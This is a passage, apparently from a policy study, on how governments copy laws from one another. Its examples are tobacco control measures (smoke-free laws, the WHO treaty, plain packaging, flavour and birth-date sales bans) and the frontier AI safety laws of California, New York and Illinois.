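In Henderson's own two cases, governments considered a foreign or neighbouring model but never adopted it. Polish experts proposed reforms to long-term care for old people in 2007 and 2015, based mainly on Germany's system, with help from German ministries and the World Bank. Both attempts failed. The two main parties would not cooperate, money was short, and unfinished bills lapse at the end of each Polish parliament. Some parties had also stopped treating Western models as the natural choice and wanted a distinctly Polish one. Because Poland never adopted the German system, we don't know whether it would have worked there.

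The Australian case is more encouraging because other governments learned from one state's problems. Between 2009 and 2013, Victoria required power companies to replace old electricity meters with ones that report use in detail. The companies installed 2.8 million, covering 93 per cent of homes and small businesses. Other states considered similar schemes, but then Victoria's costs overran, bills rose, and residents complained about privacy and health. Queensland, New South Wales, Tasmania and the federal government had waited long enough to see these problems, and all cited them when they decided against compulsory replacement.

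### Passing a law without the means to apply it

Some governments adopt a law's outward form without the inspectors, courts or money to apply it. The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call this isomorphic (same-shaped) mimicry in *Looking Like a State* (2013). The term comes from biology, where some harmless snakes have the coloured bands of venomous ones, which protects them from predators.

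After 1991 Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in its region, yet companies systematically violated shareholders' rights, and surveys found that people did not trust the courts. Assessors have rated Uganda's anti-corruption laws among the best in the world, but corruption there remains widespread. Rules on smoking in public places have also often gone unenforced.

Governments have good reasons to pass a copied law without enforcing it. A lender can read a new statute in an afternoon, but needs months to find out whether judges apply it. Graziadei counts 330 World Bank projects on the rule of law since 1990, costing nearly $3 billion by the mid-2000s, and says there is rarely a simple answer to whether such laws work or merely form a "deceptive façade." The risk that a law goes unenforced should be greatest where governments adopt it through coercion or emulation, because they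 gain the loan or the respect as soon as it passes.

Sometimes legislatures copy only a law's name. Wolman (2009), in *Policy Transfer*, describes research on American enterprise zones, areas that offer businesses special terms to locate there. States adopted the popular label for very different programmes, so an advocate who counts the states with a policy of that name may be counting several different policies.

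Copying a law's form without its function is not always harmful. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained family businesses that raised money from relatives. Kinship ties also ensured that people paid their debts, so the firms managed without company law. A safety law has no such substitute unless companies already have their own reasons to act safely.

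### How well one place's results predict another's

A copied law may have a different effect even when the new government applies it fully. The best evidence on how much results vary comes from development programmes, such as cash payments to poor families, because researchers have tested the same kind of programme in many countries. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared these tests and found large differences in effect. The collection contained 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, according to Collins's *Generalisability*.

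In a presentation of the work, Vivalt reported that someone predicting the result of another study of the same programme, without considering its particular features, would be right 67 per cent of the time about whether the programme helped or harmed. A coin toss would be right half the time.

The forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations? (link)* quotes an early draft's figures for a typical programme and outcome. In that draft, 37 per cent of studies found a statistically significant benefit, 5 per cent found significant harm and 58 per cent found no significant effect. Even after one study had found a significant benefit, the next had a 61 per cent chance of finding no significant effect. Many of these studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, so the figures do not mean that most programmes fail.

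A programme's results can differ between places because of chance in who took part, or because it really works better in some places. Suppose its true effect averages +2 across many places, with a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of places have an effect between 0 and +4, and about one in six suffers harm. Even if a study measured the effect in one place perfectly, its sign would match the sign in another place only about 73 per cent of the time.

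Foreign evidence should therefore count for less. In the earlier Bayesian example, a result of +2 with a standard error of 1 moved an opponent's estimate from −4 to −1, but this assumed that the law would work equally well in the legislator's own country. If true effects instead vary between countries with a standard deviation of 2, the foreign result has a standard error of √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 as an estimate of the law's effect at home, because both countries may differ from the average. The result's weight falls from 1 to 1/9. The opponent then moves only to −3.4, and the undecided legislator moves to +1 instead of +1.8.

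Vivalt also found smaller effects in government programmes than in those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size. This suggests a successful pilot will lose some of its effect when a government takes it over. But taking features of the studies into account appreciably reduced the unexplained variation in effects, so some of that variation is predictable. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for copied laws, whose effects may vary more or less than those of cash payments.

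### What a copier should ask

Before copying a law, a government needs to know how it produced its original effect and whether the same conditions exist at home. A seat belt law leads police to fine drivers, the fines lead people to wear belts, and the belts protect them in a crash. This works only if cars have belts, police stop drivers, and the people most likely to crash comply. Britain seems to have met the first two conditions better than the third.

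The political scientist Richard Rose, whose work Wolman summarises, suggests that policies transfer less well if they depend on institutions or other programmes that the copier lacks. He also expects simple policies, with a single goal and a direct link between cause and effect, to transfer better than complex ones. He supported this with examples but did not test it formally. Wolman cites a later study of 57 policies in the American states, which found that simple ones spread faster, but it measured adoption and not effect.

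A copier can put these points as practical questions:

- What did people do differently because of the law, and did that cause the improvement?
- Which provisions, agencies and other laws made them do it?
- Does the new place have these, or something that could do the same job?
- Did the law also work in places unlike the first?
- Who will apply it, and do they understand it?

Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously suggest borrowing from a country with a similar legal history, or spending heavily on information and training before the law passes. A government can also check early whether the law is changing behavior. It may take years to learn whether a seat belt law has saved lives, but roadside observers can count drivers wearing belts within weeks.

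## Tobacco control: which laws spread, which stalled, and what they achieved

Advocates have carried the same few tobacco laws from one legislature to another for half a century. Conditions favour copying because tobacco kills about eight million people a year, scientists settled the question of harm decades ago, and a smoke-free restaurant works in much the same way in any country. Most of the laws still spread slowly, because the companies that opposed them also worked across borders. Smoke-free laws have spread widely and improved health. Plain packaging took longer, partly because several governments waited for Australia to defend it in court. Bans on selling tobacco to younger generations are now passing in some places and stalling in others, and they are being copied before anyone knows what they achieve.

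### Smoke-free places

American campaigners for smoke-free places did much of their early work in city councils, where the tobacco lobby was weaker than in state capitals. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to cigarettes. They built a separate measure for each of the four reasons why governments adopt one another's policies.

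| Reason | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in a city's odds of adopting, each reason tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's people living in cities that already had the rule | 49% higher for every 10 points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | 14% lower with three equal-sized neighbours |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had the rule | Three times as high |
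| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, or barred local ones | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower with preemption |

The competition measure reflects the fear that smokers would eat in the next town instead. If neither a small town nor the neighboring city, which has five times as many people, restricts smoking in restaurants, the measure is 5 for the town and 0.2 for the city. The town's is higher because it could lose far more diners relative to its size.

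All four reasons still mattered when Shipan and Volden tested them together, but the estimated effect of emulation shrank most. A city whose larger neighbour had acted had about 58 per cent higher odds of adopting, down from three times the odds when the reasons were tested separately, because much of what had looked like emulation was learning. The estimated effect of emulation also fell by nearly half after two years, while those of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

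The reasons differed with a city's size. A larger neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59 per cent in a city of 50,000 people and by 34 per cent in a city of 500,000, and had no effect in cities of about 1.2 million. Fear of losing business to an equal-sized neighbour disappeared once a city reached about 147,000 people. Large cities learned more from others, probably because they have more staff to study them. Small and large cities were equally vulnerable to preemption.

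The evidence on learning is weaker than it appears in the table. Shipan and Volden could not measure how well each city's rule had worked, so they measured how many people other cities' rules covered, reasoning that governments can learn only from rules that somebody has tried. They defend this measure by noting that cities rarely repealed the rules and that health researchers had found benefits. Campaigners who moved from place to place could also have produced the pattern, as with DellaVigna and Kim's state policies.

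Local laws might also affect state legislatures, either by building support for a state law or by relieving the pressure for one. Shipan and Volden (2006) tested both possibilities in *Bottom-Up Federalism*. Local laws made state action more likely where legislatures were professional and health advocates were strong, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*.

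In March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in nearly all enclosed workplaces, including pubs. Norway and New Zealand followed that year and Italy in January 2005, and more than 70 countries now have comprehensive bans. Irish inspectors found that more than nine in ten workplaces complied in the first year, and campaigners elsewhere could use this to answer the claim that drinkers would ignore the law.

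Early evidence overstated the health benefit of smoking bans. Helena, Montana, banned smoking in public places in 2002, and a court suspended the ban six months later. Richard Sargent and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2004 that the local hospital had admitted 24 people with heart attacks in those six months, against an average of 40 in the same months of other years. Such small numbers can easily mislead. Using national records, Michelle Sims and colleagues estimated that England's 2007 ban reduced emergency heart attack admissions by 2.4 per cent, or about 1,200 in the first year. A 2016 Cochrane review of 77 studies found consistent evidence that smoking bans reduced heart disease, but mixed evidence on whether they led people to smoke less. A legislature that copied the law because of Helena's results would have got a real benefit, but a much smaller one than it expected.

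### How the industry used preemption

Tobacco companies often lost in city councils, so they asked state legislatures to take away the councils' power to regulate tobacco. The industry began this effort in 1985, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025), and the number of preemptive laws rose sharply in the 1990s. North Carolina's law gave local governments three months to act before it took effect. According to Shipan and Volden, they passed 89 rules in those months, compared with 16 in all the years before, which suggests that many had been willing to act.

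Chakraborty and colleagues found that 18 states barred local smoke-free workplace laws at some time between 1999 and 2021, 11 of them throughout. Where a state lifted the bar, local action often resumed. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while the bar was in force and 27 did after it ended. In Louisiana, none did while it was in force and 21 did afterwards. In Nevada and Rhode Island, no locality passed such a law after the bar was lifted, but both states had adopted statewide restrictions by then.

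Many local governments in states with preemption laws still passed rules on matters those laws did not cover, such as e-cigarettes or smoking in parks. States that repealed their bans on local action took 11 years on average to do so, according to *Big Tobacco set public health back decades by pitting states against cities*, by the campaign group Corporate Accountability. West Virginia has a weak state law but allows stronger local ones, which protect 65.1 per cent of residents in workplaces, restaurants and bars, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *What is Preemption?*, whereas towns in Pennsylvania, Oklahoma and Tennessee may not go beyond their states' weak rules.

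### The tobacco treaty

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control began as a proposal from two American lawyers. In the early 1990s Allyn Taylor argued that the WHO should use its neglected power to make treaties, and Ruth Roemer, who taught public health law in California, took the idea to anti-tobacco campaigners. Some WHO officials preferred a non-binding code. Health ministers voted in 1996 to start work on the convention, but little happened until Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, became head of the WHO in 1998 and made it a priority.

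Governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control from 2000 to 2003. Health groups from many countries formed the Framework Convention Alliance, which gave small delegations legal advice and published a daily bulletin. In the bulletin, the Alliance awarded an orchid to the most helpful government and a dirty ashtray to the least helpful. African and Southeast Asian governments negotiated as blocs for a strong text, while the United States, Japan and Germany pressed for a weaker one. The treaty came into force in 2005 and now has 183 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

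Much of the money for tobacco control in poorer countries came after the treaty. Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, began funding it in 2006, and the Gates Foundation joined in 2008. Their grants paid for local campaign groups, lawyers and government staff. In 2008 the WHO condensed the treaty's main demands into a package called MPOWER, which covers monitoring, smoke-free places, help with quitting, warnings, advertising bans and taxes. Officials could use it as a checklist, and campaigners could use its scores to embarrass lagging governments.

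Kenya's law shows how the treaty worked in one country. For *Facilitators and barriers in the formulation and implementation of tobacco control policies* (2018), Mohamed, Juma and colleagues interviewed 39 officials, campaigners and others there. Kenya had drafted a weak bill in 1998. In 2004 the president's wife visited a children's cancer ward and had the treaty put before the cabinet, which approved and ratified it on the same day. Supporters then introduced a bill every year until parliament passed one in 2007, an election year. One interviewee called the act "the mirror image" of the treaty.

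Detailed regulations followed only in 2014. British American Tobacco sued, alleging that the government had violated the constitution in making them, and a court suspended them in 2015. The government won, and the regulations took effect in September 2016, twelve years after ratification. Mohamed and colleagues still found enforcement weak, because agencies lacked money and were unclear about who should do what.

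In richer countries the treaty worked more as a minimum standard. Linnansaari, Ollila and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Tobacco-Free Generation* that all five Nordic countries had adopted its core measures to some extent, helped by European Union rules. Individual countries with strong health groups went further. In 2001 Iceland passed the first ban on displaying tobacco in shops, and every other Nordic country except Sweden followed. The common rules also left the countries with similar gaps, especially for newer nicotine products.

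*The policy implementation playbook* (Matthes, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reports that 107 countries had reached the highest level in at least two of the treaty's policy areas by 2024. The count measures whether governments have turned the treaty into national or local policy, so it shows wide adoption but little about enforcement.

### Did the treaty reduce smoking?

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the most discouraging results in the BMJ in 2019. They compiled cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which together smoked more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. They found no sign that global consumption began to fall faster after governments adopted the treaty in 2003, either when they tested for a change in the trend or when they compared actual consumption with a projection of the earlier trend.

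Countries differed widely around the global average. Annual consumption per adult was over 1,000 cigarettes lower than projected in high-income and European countries, but over 500 higher in low- and middle-income and Asian countries. Tobacco companies were seeking new customers in the second group during the same years, so the treaty may have slowed a rise there without stopping it, though a comparison of trends cannot show whether it did.

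Critics objected that in 2003 governments had only agreed on the text. Kenya's case supports them, since its regulations took effect after Hoffman's data end. A global average also depends heavily on China, where people smoke about two fifths of the world's cigarettes and the government has adopted few strong measures.

Shannon Gravely, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2017) compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell by an extra 1.57 percentage points between 2005 and 2015 for each additional measure that a country adopted at the highest level. However, people in countries with strong laws may already have been giving up. Guillermo Paraje and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the treaty itself by using the dates on which 171 countries ratified it. They concluded that ratification had reduced smoking, most clearly among young people.

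These findings can all be true, because the measures seem to work where governments adopt them in full, but many governments did little for years after ratifying the treaty. Gravely's result is more useful to someone copying a tobacco law, because it concerns the measures that a legislature would pass.

### Plain packaging

Plain packaging laws remove logos and brand colours from tobacco packs and put the brand name in standard lettering. Canada considered such a law in 1994 and dropped it after American companies argued that it would breach a trade agreement. Australia passed the first national law in 2011, under the health minister Nicola Roxon, and required plain packs from December 2012.

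Opponents challenged the law in three places:

- In Australia's High Court, companies argued that the government had taken their trademarks without compensation. They lost by six judges to one in 2012.
- Philip Morris Asia sued under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015, because the company had bought its stake in the Australian business when it could already foresee the dispute.
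- Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization. Ukraine suspended its complaint, and the others lost in 2018. Two appealed and lost again in 2020.

Some governments waited before adopting plain packaging. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait until the legal position was clearer, and passed its law in 2016. Britain postponed a decision in 2013 to see results from Australia, then commissioned a review by the paediatrician Cyril Chantler, who concluded that plain packs would probably bring a modest but important fall in smoking. Britain and Ireland both legislated in March 2015, before the investment ruling. Norway followed in 2017, and Finland and Denmark did so later. By 2023 about 25 countries and territories had adopted plain packaging.

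New Zealand's ministers waited to learn whether they could defend the law in court, while Britain's waited to learn whether it would reduce smoking. Australia's court victories were much clearer evidence on the first question than its smoking figures were on the second.

The Australian government's 2016 review estimated that packaging changes had lowered the smoking rate by 0.55 percentage points in just under three years, about a quarter of the total fall over that period. The review couldn't fully separate the effect of plain packs from that of the larger picture warnings introduced at the same time. Ashok Kaul and Michael Wolf found no effect on smoking among minors in a 2014 study that Philip Morris International paid for, but an effect of that size would be hard to detect in a small survey. A country that adopts plain packs and already has large warnings would probably see a smaller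 effect than Australia's 0.55 points.

### Flavour bans

Menthol and other flavours make it easier to start smoking, and menthol makes it harder to stop. Zatoński, Silver and colleagues (2022), in *Menthol and flavored tobacco products in LMICs*, found that between 2005 and 2019 the typical share of cigarettes with menthol or a flavour capsule rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent in upper middle-income countries and from 2.5 to 6.5 per cent in lower middle-income countries.

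Brazil's health regulator banned flavours and other additives in tobacco products in 2012. Companies and their allies went to court, lobbied, organised demonstrations by tobacco farmers and commissioned studies that questioned the reasons for the ban. They argued that it would destroy jobs and encourage smuggling. The Supreme Court split five to five in 2018, which left the ban in place but let companies keep challenging it in lower courts. In one survey 60 per cent of smokers supported a ban on all additives, so the delay had little to do with public resistance.

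Ethiopia banned flavoured tobacco in 2015 as part of its first comprehensive tobacco law. Zatoński and colleagues report industry interference with the law, but none aimed at the flavour ban. A state-controlled company still had a monopoly on cigarettes, so multinational companies had little to lose. The ban's effect is hard to judge because Zatoński and colleagues' market data did not cover any low-income country.

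The best evidence comes from Canada, which banned menthol cigarettes nationally in 2017. Fong and colleagues compared menthol smokers with other smokers before and after Canadian bans, and found in 2022 that menthol smokers were 7.3 percentage points more likely to have quit. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a menthol ban the same year. Despite the strong results from a similar neighboring country, the Biden administration delayed the ban, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

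### Banning sales by date of birth

Some governments have tried to end smoking gradually by banning tobacco sales to anyone born after a set date, so the legal age rises by a year every year. A group in Singapore that included the mathematician Jon Berrick proposed the idea in 2010. No country had results from such a ban when legislatures first considered it.

| Country | Born on or after | What happened |
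|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1 January 2009 | Passed in December 2022, repealed in February 2024 |
| Malaysia | 1 January 2007 | Government removed it from a bill in November 2023 |
| Maldives | 1 January 2007 | Took effect in November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 1 January 2009 | Passed in April 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Vietnam | 1 January 2010 | Experts proposed it in October 2026 |

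New Zealand's law would also have cut the nicotine in cigarettes to very low levels and reduced the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600. A new coalition government took office after the October 2023 election and repealed all three measures before any had taken effect. It needed the revenue from continued tobacco sales to help fund tax cuts.

Malaysia's proposal to ban tobacco sales by birth date stalled when the prime minister dissolved parliament in 2022. The next government brought it back, then dropped it after the attorney general advised that treating citizens differently in this way could breach the constitution's guarantee of equality. In the United States, by contrast, the town of Brookline, Massachusetts, banned sales to anyone born after 1 January 2000, and the state's highest court upheld the rule in 2024. More than a dozen nearby towns have copied it.

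Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a similar law in October 2023, a few weeks before New Zealand's new government promised to repeal its own. The bill lapsed when Sunak called an election, but the Labour government that won introduced its own version. Because MPs of both main parties had supported the idea, the change of government only delayed the law. It was passed in April 2026 (Association of Directors of Public Health, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Shops may not sell tobacco, herbal smoking products or cigarette papers to anyone in the affected group, and adults may not buy them for people in that group (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*).

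The British version left out the low-nicotine rule and the large cut in the number of shops. Driss Ait Ouakrim and colleagues, who modelled the effects of New Zealand's law, expected most of the health gain to come from reducing nicotine, because that would affect people who already smoke. A birth-date ban can only prevent people from starting, so its benefits take decades to build up. Britain copied the part that was easier to pass, so New Zealand's forecasts for the whole package are a poor guide to what the British law will achieve. A month before the law started, ASH, which campaigned for it, nonetheless called its start "the beginning of the end for smoking".

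The Maldives went further than Britain by banning use as well as sales. It also doubled its import duty on cigarettes in late 2024. Hameed (2026), in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn*, reports that parliament halved the duty in July 2026, which should cut the price of a pack from about 250 rufiyaa to 125. President Mohamed Muizzu denied that this was a reversal and said that smokers were turning to products that did more damage to their lungs. The cut did not repeal the birth-date ban, which is in a separate law, but cheaper cigarettes will make the ban harder to enforce.

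Within weeks, the Indian news agency ANI's *Maldives Tobacco Tax Cut Sparks Debate on Balancing Taxation and Enforcement* (2026) presented the cut as a lesson for India about smuggling. It drew the same lesson from Bhutan, which had relaxed its restrictions after smuggling undermined a ban on sales. The experts ANI quoted still supported high taxes if governments also enforced the law. Tuoi Tre News' *Experts propose lifetime ban on tobacco sales for individuals born from 2010* (2026) describes a proposal in Vietnam. Legislators there can cite Britain for the ban and New Zealand against it, but neither country has results from such a ban.

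### How South Africa lost its lead

South Africa's first democratic government, elected in 1994, treated tobacco as a matter of racial justice and made the country a leader in tobacco control in Africa. It raised taxes, restricted smoking in public and banned advertising. The last amendments came in 2008. For *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference* (2025), Zatoński, Bertscher and colleagues conducted 20 interviews with researchers, campaigners, officials, a journalist and two industry representatives to find out why progress stopped.

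The health department published a new bill in 2018 to make indoor public places entirely smoke-free and require plain packs. Parliament received it only in 2022 and had not passed it by January 2025. The people interviewed said companies campaigned at every stage, trying to influence the government's assessment of the bill's economic impact, lobbying officials, paying for favourable research and forming alliances with other businesses. In surveys, 19.4 per cent of people over 15 smoked in 2017 and 25.8 per cent in 2021.

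Tobacco companies also adapted to South African politics. Many people saw the main trade association as representing white-owned foreign companies. After it closed, the large companies worked through a new alliance that included the Black Tobacco Farmers' Association and promised to support rural communities. This resembles the localisation that Acharya described in Southeast Asia, except that here opponents of a foreign proposal did the adapting.

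The industry's main argument was that stricter laws would increase smuggling. In South Africa, illegal cigarettes grew from under 5 per cent of the market in 2009 to about 60 per cent in 2021, but taxes barely rose in real terms over that period. Researchers blamed weak policing, political corruption under President Jacob Zuma and a five-month ban on tobacco sales during the COVID-19 pandemic. Large and small companies accused each other of the smuggling, and the government abandoned a system for tracking cigarettes in 2020. Smuggling is a real problem for tobacco laws, but South Africa's experience does not show that high taxes caused it.

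*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 30 countries. Campaign groups score each government from 0 to 100 on how far it lets the industry influence policy. Brunei scored 15 and the Dominican Republic 96. A score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.9 points less on a 23-point range of tobacco measures and a daily smoking rate 1.7 percentage points higher. The association with smoking appeared in men but not in women.

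This is a correlation, and the index partly measures the government's own choices. A government that favors the tobacco industry will meet its lobbyists and pass weak laws, whether or not the meetings change anything. The link to weaker laws also disappeared among countries where the state owns all or much of a tobacco company, perhaps because those governments have their own reason to protect sales.

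### What companies do after a law passes

Tobacco companies keep resisting laws after they take effect. Matthes and colleagues reviewed 308 articles and news reports on what the companies did in about 50 countries after governments adopted advertising bans, packaging rules, flavour restrictions and smoke-free laws, and sorted this conduct into five tactics.

| Tactic | What companies do | Example |
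|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive adaptation | Prepare customers before the law takes effect | Redesigning shopfronts in brand colours before an advertising ban |
| Disregard | Ignore a clear rule | Continuing to sponsor events |
| Token implementation | Comply in appearance only | Using health warnings that smokers can remove |
| Circumvention | Exploit gaps in the wording | Replacing banned words such as "light" with colours |
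| Influence through others | Work on shops, bars and enforcement officers | Encouraging bars to let customers smoke |

Circumvention was the most common response from tobacco companies. It appeared in 80 per cent of the sources on advertising rules, usually because companies had moved promotion to places that the law covered poorly, such as shop displays and websites. Companies mostly responded to flavour restrictions by changing the product. After the European Union banned menthol cigarettes in 2020, for example, shops sold menthol cards that smokers could slip into an ordinary pack. Token compliance was mostly limited to rules on health warnings.

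These percentages are shares of publications, not incidents, and most of the sources concern a few countries, including the United States, Australia and India. The review cannot show how often companies evade laws in countries where nobody monitors them. Matthes and colleagues cite other studies showing that enforcement is often incomplete, particularly in poorer countries.

The review is most useful for drafting laws. A legislature that copies an early law word for word also copies the gaps that companies have already found. A later adopter can close those gaps, for instance by banning flavours in accessories as well as in cigarettes. Britain left many details of its 2026 act to later regulations, which companies can still try to influence even if they lose the vote in parliament. In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, Nixon (2026), head of Philip Morris International's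 business in the UK and Ireland, called the act a step forward and discussed what should come next.

### The industry copied its own methods

Tobacco companies had an international network before health campaigners did. In 2000 a WHO-appointed committee led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner examined internal documents that American lawsuits had forced companies to release. It reported that companies had paid supposedly independent scientists and used other organisations to undermine the WHO's work. One of these organisations was the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which spoke for farmers in poorer countries but was funded by cigarette companies.

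Tobacco companies made the same arguments in country after country. They warned of lost jobs and smuggling in both Brazil and South Africa, and Zatoński and colleagues found that their methods in each resembled those researchers had seen elsewhere. Preemption laws spread between American states in a similar way. Companies could reuse a tactic even when they were unsure it would win, because delay alone was profitable. In Brazil, they could keep selling flavoured products while the flavour ban was in court.

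Legal threats against tobacco laws spread especially easily between countries. Philip Morris sued Uruguay in 2010 over large health warnings and a rule that allowed only one version of each brand. Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for the defence, and Uruguay won in 2016. When Togo, a far poorer country, considered plain packaging, Philip Morris warned it of litigation, and Togo chose picture warnings instead. Australia spent more than A$20 million defending its packaging law against Philip Morris and recovered only part of the money. In 2015 Bloomberg and the Gates Foundation set up a fund to help poorer governments defend their tobacco laws against such lawsuits.

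## Frontier AI laws in US states

A frontier AI law places safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. California enacted the first in September 2025, and within ten months New York and Illinois had enacted laws with much of the same wording. Unlike cities that restricted smoking in the 1990s, New York and Illinois could not look at how the rules had worked elsewhere. They copied a text that California enacted after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. Most of the duties in the enacted text were close to what the leading AI companies already did.

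### California's two attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a duty that people called the kill switch. It would also have required companies that supplied computing power for training to check who their customers were, and placed duties on outside auditors. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and at least $100 million of computing to train. The 10²⁶ figure came from a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden.

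Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for senators, lists three campaign groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September. Like SB 1047, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the objection in his veto message cannot be the main reason he rejected the earlier bill.

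The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they decide that a model is dangerous, what precautions they then take, and how they keep the model from thieves;
- follow that framework;
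- publish a report on each new model when they release it, with a summary of their risk assessments;
- send the state a confidential summary, usually every three months, of the risks from using their models inside the company;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger.

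The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company liable for it. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

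Under SB 53, a company chooses its own tests and precautions. The state can punish it for breaking its promises or hiding them, but not for promising too little, because the law sets no level of safety that a model must reach.

### What each legislature kept

The table follows the main provisions from SB 1047 to Illinois's act. RAISE, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, is New York's law.

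| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE, earlier versions (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m to train | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m to train | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | None | $500m | $500m | $500m |
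| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Dropped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duty to be able to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | Dropped | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
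| In force from | Never | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Every version kept the requirements to publish a framework and report incidents, but none of the enacted laws includes the duties that would have let a state stop a company from releasing or running a model. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, likewise describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

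Anthropic's Mythos model illustrates what the release ban would have covered. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations because the model could find security flaws in software on a large scale. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that another company might have decided differently.

Published accounts disagree on when these laws take effect. CSIS gives January 2027 for SB 53, but the 2027 date in the statute is when the state's first reports fall due. The statute sets no starting date of its own, and Californian laws of that kind ordinarily take effect on the next 1 January. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* accordingly gives 1 January 2026. For Illinois, some news coverage gives 2028, when the framework and audit duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*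 (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the act itself, including its whistleblower rules.

### New York replaces its own law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

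Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and completed its passage on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and replaced the entire original article with one based on California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

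Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) note in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that New York's new text copies California's directly in many places. California's act opens with a declaration that California leads the world in AI innovation, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) opens with the same declaration about New York.

The drafters adapted some of the text. California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and write further reporting rules, and it charges the large developers for the cost. The act exempts university research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated in New York.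 The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this geographic limit could help the act survive a claim that the state is regulating business beyond its borders.

New York's drafters also missed a cross-reference. California exempts companies' summaries of internal risk from its public records law, and the exemption cites the section that requires the summaries. New York moved that requirement to a different section but didn't update the citation, so its exemption points to a section that requires no such summary. A court would probably still read the exemption as the legislature intended. Venezuela made a far more serious mistake of the same kind when it copied Mexico's tax blacklist.

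New York left out California's whistleblower section. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York's general whistleblower law may already protect AI developers' employees. CSIS calls the omission a missed opportunity, since such protection costs little and can give early warning. New York also left out CalCompute, California's plan for a public computing cluster, which depends on separate funding from California's legislature.

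### Illinois combines the two

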